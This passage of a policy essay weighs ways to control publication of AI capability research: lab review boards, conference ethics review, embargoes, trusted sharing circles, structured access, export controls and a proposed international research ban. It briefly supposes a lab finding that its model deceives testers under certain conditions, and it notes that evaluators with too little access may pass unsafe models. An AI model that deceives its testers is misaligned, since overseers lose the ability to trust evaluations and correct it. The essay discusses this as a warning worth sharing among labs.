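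|---|---|---|---|
| Author self-assessment | The researchers | Who could misuse the work, and how | They want to publish and may know little about misuse |
| Review board in a laboratory | Safety staff advise, managers decide | Effects on rivals, misuse and safety research | Managers overrule it or use it to protect the business |
| Conference review | Reviewers and organisers | The same, judged from the paper | The preprint is often already online |
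| Embargo | Whoever sets the date or trigger | How long the danger will last | Another group publishes, or the danger outlasts the delay |
| Trusted circle | Its members | Whom to trust | Members leak the finding or use it to compete |
| Structured access | The developer | Who the users are and what they do | Users copy the model's abilities, and testers see too little |

### Authors, boards and conferences

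Authors usually understand their own work best, but they also want to publish it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined how 54 papers on AI agents that attack computers dealt with possible misuse. Only eight reported a concrete countermeasure, such as telling a software maker about a flaw or limiting who could get the tool. Half the papers withheld their source code or prompts, but only 44 per cent of these acknowledged possible misuse, compared with 70 per cent of the others. Withholding is therefore weak evidence that an author thought about the danger.

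*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes how its researchers consulted several offices of their university and warned Canadian government bodies before releasing the paper, which leaves out some operational details. A worm that spreads by itself is an obvious danger, and governments have people who deal with such threats, but few researchers would think to warn anyone about a better training schedule.

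In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues propose that each leading laboratory set up a review board with at least one member from each of its technical safety, governance and security teams. The board would approve most papers after reading the abstract. It would review the rest within a time limit, such as two weeks, then advise managers to publish the paper, withhold it or remove certain details. OpenAI listed 18 publications for 2022, and at that rate Wasil and colleagues expect 3 to 10 decisions to need a full review. They also want researchers to consult the board before starting a project, because a finished paper is harder to withhold.

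Under this plan, each company would decide whether the board's advice was binding. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that board members may fear retaliation if they oppose a paper their managers like. The board would also weigh the company's own interests, which makes it harder to tell a safety decision from a commercial one. The plan reserves no seat for someone who trains large models, though such a person could best judge whether a saving would hold at scale.

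Large companies already review papers before publishing them. Whittlestone and Ovadya quote a 2019 statement in which Google said it considered possible abuse before sharing research. They hoped that established procedures would stop laboratories from using misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. A review board made up of a laboratory's own employees is unlikely to prevent this, and DeepMind reportedly tightened its own review to protect its competitive position.

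A nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups wanted the whole field to share the work. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations, two for each of three groups:

- Researchers should report what their paper contributes, its likely consequences and the compute it used. They should also make discussing consequences a normal part of research.
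- Research leaders should review consequences early in a project and commend people who identify possible harms.
- Conferences and journals should assess how well authors discuss consequences. A separate review, with a wider range of experts, should consider whether a paper is too risky to publish in full.

The last two reviews are separate because authors would learn to list fewer risks if reviewers rejected papers over the risks listed.

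Conferences adopted some of these procedures. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, began requiring a statement of broader impacts in 2020. Its organisers sent 13 technically strong papers to ethics advisers that year, according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021). They rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) describes how NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist in 2021. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) reports that impact statements and ethics reviews were spreading, and that a major computer vision conference "strongly encourages" authors to discuss consequences. These reviews cover ethics in general, and neither condition NeurIPS imposed in 2020 would keep a training method secret.

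The more ambitious ideas have made less progress. Partnership on AI suggested sorting AI research into risk levels and asked the field to consider an advisory body like the US biosecurity board that reversed its advice on the bird flu papers. Five years later, *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) was still proposing review boards that would check whether a new attack model could spread dangerously before the model was published.

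Partnership on AI also recognised why general methods are hard to review. A system that predicts people's behaviour has a limited range of uses, but a new way of adjusting a model's weights is so far from any application that nobody could list all its consequences. Many capability insights are similarly general. A reviewer can estimate how much they speed up AI development, but can rarely predict which harms will follow.

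### Embargoes, trusted circles and structured access

Wasil and colleagues propose a form of embargo that they call responsive release. Researchers write up a finding and their reasons for withholding it, then store both in an encrypted archive that records the date. They publish when another team releases something sufficiently similar. If nobody does within a set period, they may publish anyway.

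The recorded date is meant to protect the researchers' credit. In the seventeenth century, Robert Hooke established his claim to a law about springs by publishing an anagram of it, and researchers can now use digital timestamps for the same purpose. Wasil and colleagues concede that a team that waits to publish will probably still have to share citations and press coverage. Somebody must also decide whether a rival's published method is similar enough to the stored one to justify releasing it. If the stored method is better, releasing it also gives everyone the improvement.

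A fixed embargo is simpler but can easily be too long or too short. Large companies could match a 1.5-fold gain by other means in about two months, so most of a six-month embargo on the method behind it would be wasted. Six months could be far too short for a method that helped people design pathogens.

Sharing within a trusted circle suits warnings better than capability insights. If a laboratory discovers that its model deceives testers under certain conditions, it could tell selected other laboratories, as Wasil and colleagues suggest. Companies in aviation and computer security already share information about threats this way. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could be such a circle. But if its members shared a cheaper training method, they would be giving it to the leading developer's closest competitors. Bostrom's argument about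 the race suggests that sharing it with them would reduce the leader's ability to be cautious more than sharing it with anyone else.

Groups that share withheld research with outsiders have to vet them. Partnership on AI points out that anyone can claim to be working on a defence, and that checking these claims takes resources and invites accusations of gatekeeping. Wasil and colleagues leave open how competing companies could cooperate legally.

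Structured access lets people use a model without possessing it. The developer can limit how much they use it, watch for abuse and cut them off without revealing how it trained the model. One weakness is that users can still distill the model, as the campaigns against Claude show. Another is that testers with too little access may miss dangers. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites work by Charnock and colleagues, who argue that restricting outside evaluators' access makes them more likely to pass an unsafe model and weakens trust in their results.

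Limited outside access is harder to arrange for an idea than for a model, because explaining the idea discloses it. The nearest equivalent would be for the laboratory to run outsiders' experiments with the secret method and return only the results. That could work for a few safety groups with well-defined questions, if they trusted the laboratory to run the experiments properly.

### A method that saves a third of the compute

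Suppose a laboratory's board receives a paper on a method that trains an equally capable model with a third less compute, a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency.

The board first has to judge whether the saving measured in small experiments will hold in large ones. On the RAND figures, large rivals need about 1.8 months to make up for the saving if it stays at a third, and 4.9 months if it grows to two-thirds, a threefold gain. Only a large training run could settle this, and a laboratory that paid for one would already be using the method to advance its own models.

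The board also has to guess how soon somebody else will find the method. The table below gives the average delay for large rivals, using the earlier model of exclusivity. Leaks and inferences from products each occur at an invented rate of 0.5 a year.

| Saving at large scale | One rediscovery a year | Four rediscoveries a year |
|---|---|---|
| A third | 1.6 months | 1.3 months |
| Two-thirds | 3.3 months | 2.1 months |

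Reviewers' disagreement about scale matters more than their disagreement about rediscovery, which amounts to little more than a week if the saving stays at a third.

The method could also help safety research. A university group with a fixed budget could train 50 per cent more models, which would be useful if it studied how training shapes behaviour, but a group that tests finished models would gain almost nothing. On the earlier calculation, if dangerous systems are two years away, slowing safety research by about 6 per cent would cancel the benefit of the delay.

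Regulators may need to know about the saving but not the method. If a rule applies only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, a developer using this method could stay 30 per cent below the limit and still match a model trained slightly above it. The laboratory could report the size of the saving to the regulator in confidence, to avoid alerting rivals, and the regulator could then lower the limit. The laboratory could also publish any safety results with the training details removed, one of the options in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*.

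Two reviewers could accept all these figures and still disagree. One considers this paper alone, sees a delay of a few weeks and approves publication. The other considers what would happen if every group released this kind of work, a question from Wasil and colleagues' questionnaire. Many small delays could add up to a long one, so this reviewer withholds the paper as part of a general practice. A third might object that their own laboratory will use the method to train a stronger model whether or not the paper is published, and that the board is only deciding whether competitors can do the same.

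The managers can use the questionnaire to identify these differences, but not to resolve them. Partnership on AI also suggests asking why the researchers might, a year from now, regret having published or regret having withheld. Here they might regret publishing if the saving turned out to grow with scale, and regret withholding if a rival published the same method a month later. The case for withholding a single paper is weak when the method is this small and has no particular link to weapons.

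### What governments can already restrict

Governments can overrule these procedures, but their existing powers are poorly suited to AI training methods. The Invention Secrecy Act, which the US government used against cryptographers in 1978, applies to patent applications, so it doesn't reach methods that companies keep as trade secrets. The Atomic Energy Act treats nuclear weapons designs as "born secret," or classified from the moment someone thinks of them, but no such rule covers AI.

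Export controls restrict what people may send abroad, including some software and technical knowledge. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which a group of countries coordinate their export controls, added software for breaking into computers to its list. The European Union has a similar rule. These controls might cover a model built for hacking, but are unlikely to cover a general method for training models more cheaply. If such a method were controlled, the American exemption for research meant for publication could make it easier for a university to publish the method than to share it privately with a trusted colleague abroad.

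In June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mainly about getting AI into military and intelligence work faster. One paragraph gives the heads of the defence and energy departments, national intelligence and the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI, including from distillation. The government could help companies vet staff, share intelligence about threats, stage mock attacks and secure data centres. Aschenbrenner had asked for much the same help, and companies would probably need it to reach RAND's highest security levels.

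The public text of Trump's national security AI memorandum doesn't limit what researchers may publish, though the memorandum also calls for a classified annex. Companies could lose government contracts under it, but for conduct such as restricting the government's use of their models. Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the government cannot build the best models itself and so has to influence the companies through contracts and partnerships. He wants Congress to put the main elements into law. The elements he lists concern weapons, surveillance and testing, and none would require a company to keep its research secret.

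### A ban on some research

MIRI's governance team wants governments to go much further. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks until it is safe to do so, which could take decades. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 used, and monitor those above 10^22. It would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence, because better methods would let developers do more within these limits.

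Unlike a closed publication norm, such a ban would also restrain the discoverer, which matters most to people who fear loss of control.

Governments would still have to decide which research to ban. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) leaves that question aside and lists 28 ways to check compliance, including rewards for whistleblowers, inspectors inside companies and review of papers before publication. Scher acknowledges that the effects of research are hard to predict, so a government reviewer would face much the same problem as the laboratory's board.

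A ban could also drive research underground. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett, which found that about half of the methods used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, to develop. The proposed agreement would allow up to 16 of these chips outside monitored sites, and 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025. A small group could therefore do a good deal of banned research on chips it was allowed to own.

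Scher argues that methods whose value appears only at large scale need more chips and are easier to detect. Inspectors could also check large training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would keep people from using a secret discovery on a monitored cluster. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. Secret data centres remain the hardest problem, especially if AI systems learn to do the research without human experts who might talk.

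In the United States, free-speech law would be another obstacle. Courts rarely let the government stop a publication in advance. In 1979 the government obtained a temporary order against the *Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on whether the "born secret" rule was constitutional. A ban on running certain experiments might be easier to defend in court than a ban on describing them.

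Rules of this kind can also favour established companies. Partnership on AI warned that even internal review could put small organisations at a disadvantage if it became standard, because they can't afford elaborate procedures. MIRI's plan would let current developers keep selling their existing models but bar everyone, including them, from training better ones, so they would have mixed feelings about it. Scher also warns that governments could misuse some of the checks to conduct surveillance, repress political opposition or suppress legitimate research.

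Countries outside the agreement could undo it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. An agreement between the two countries might gain a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere. They expect American and Chinese pressure to bring in nearly everyone else, but admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. They propose sanctions against countries that still refused and, if necessary, action to disrupt the work, which could lead to a confrontation between states over research that one of them considers harmless.
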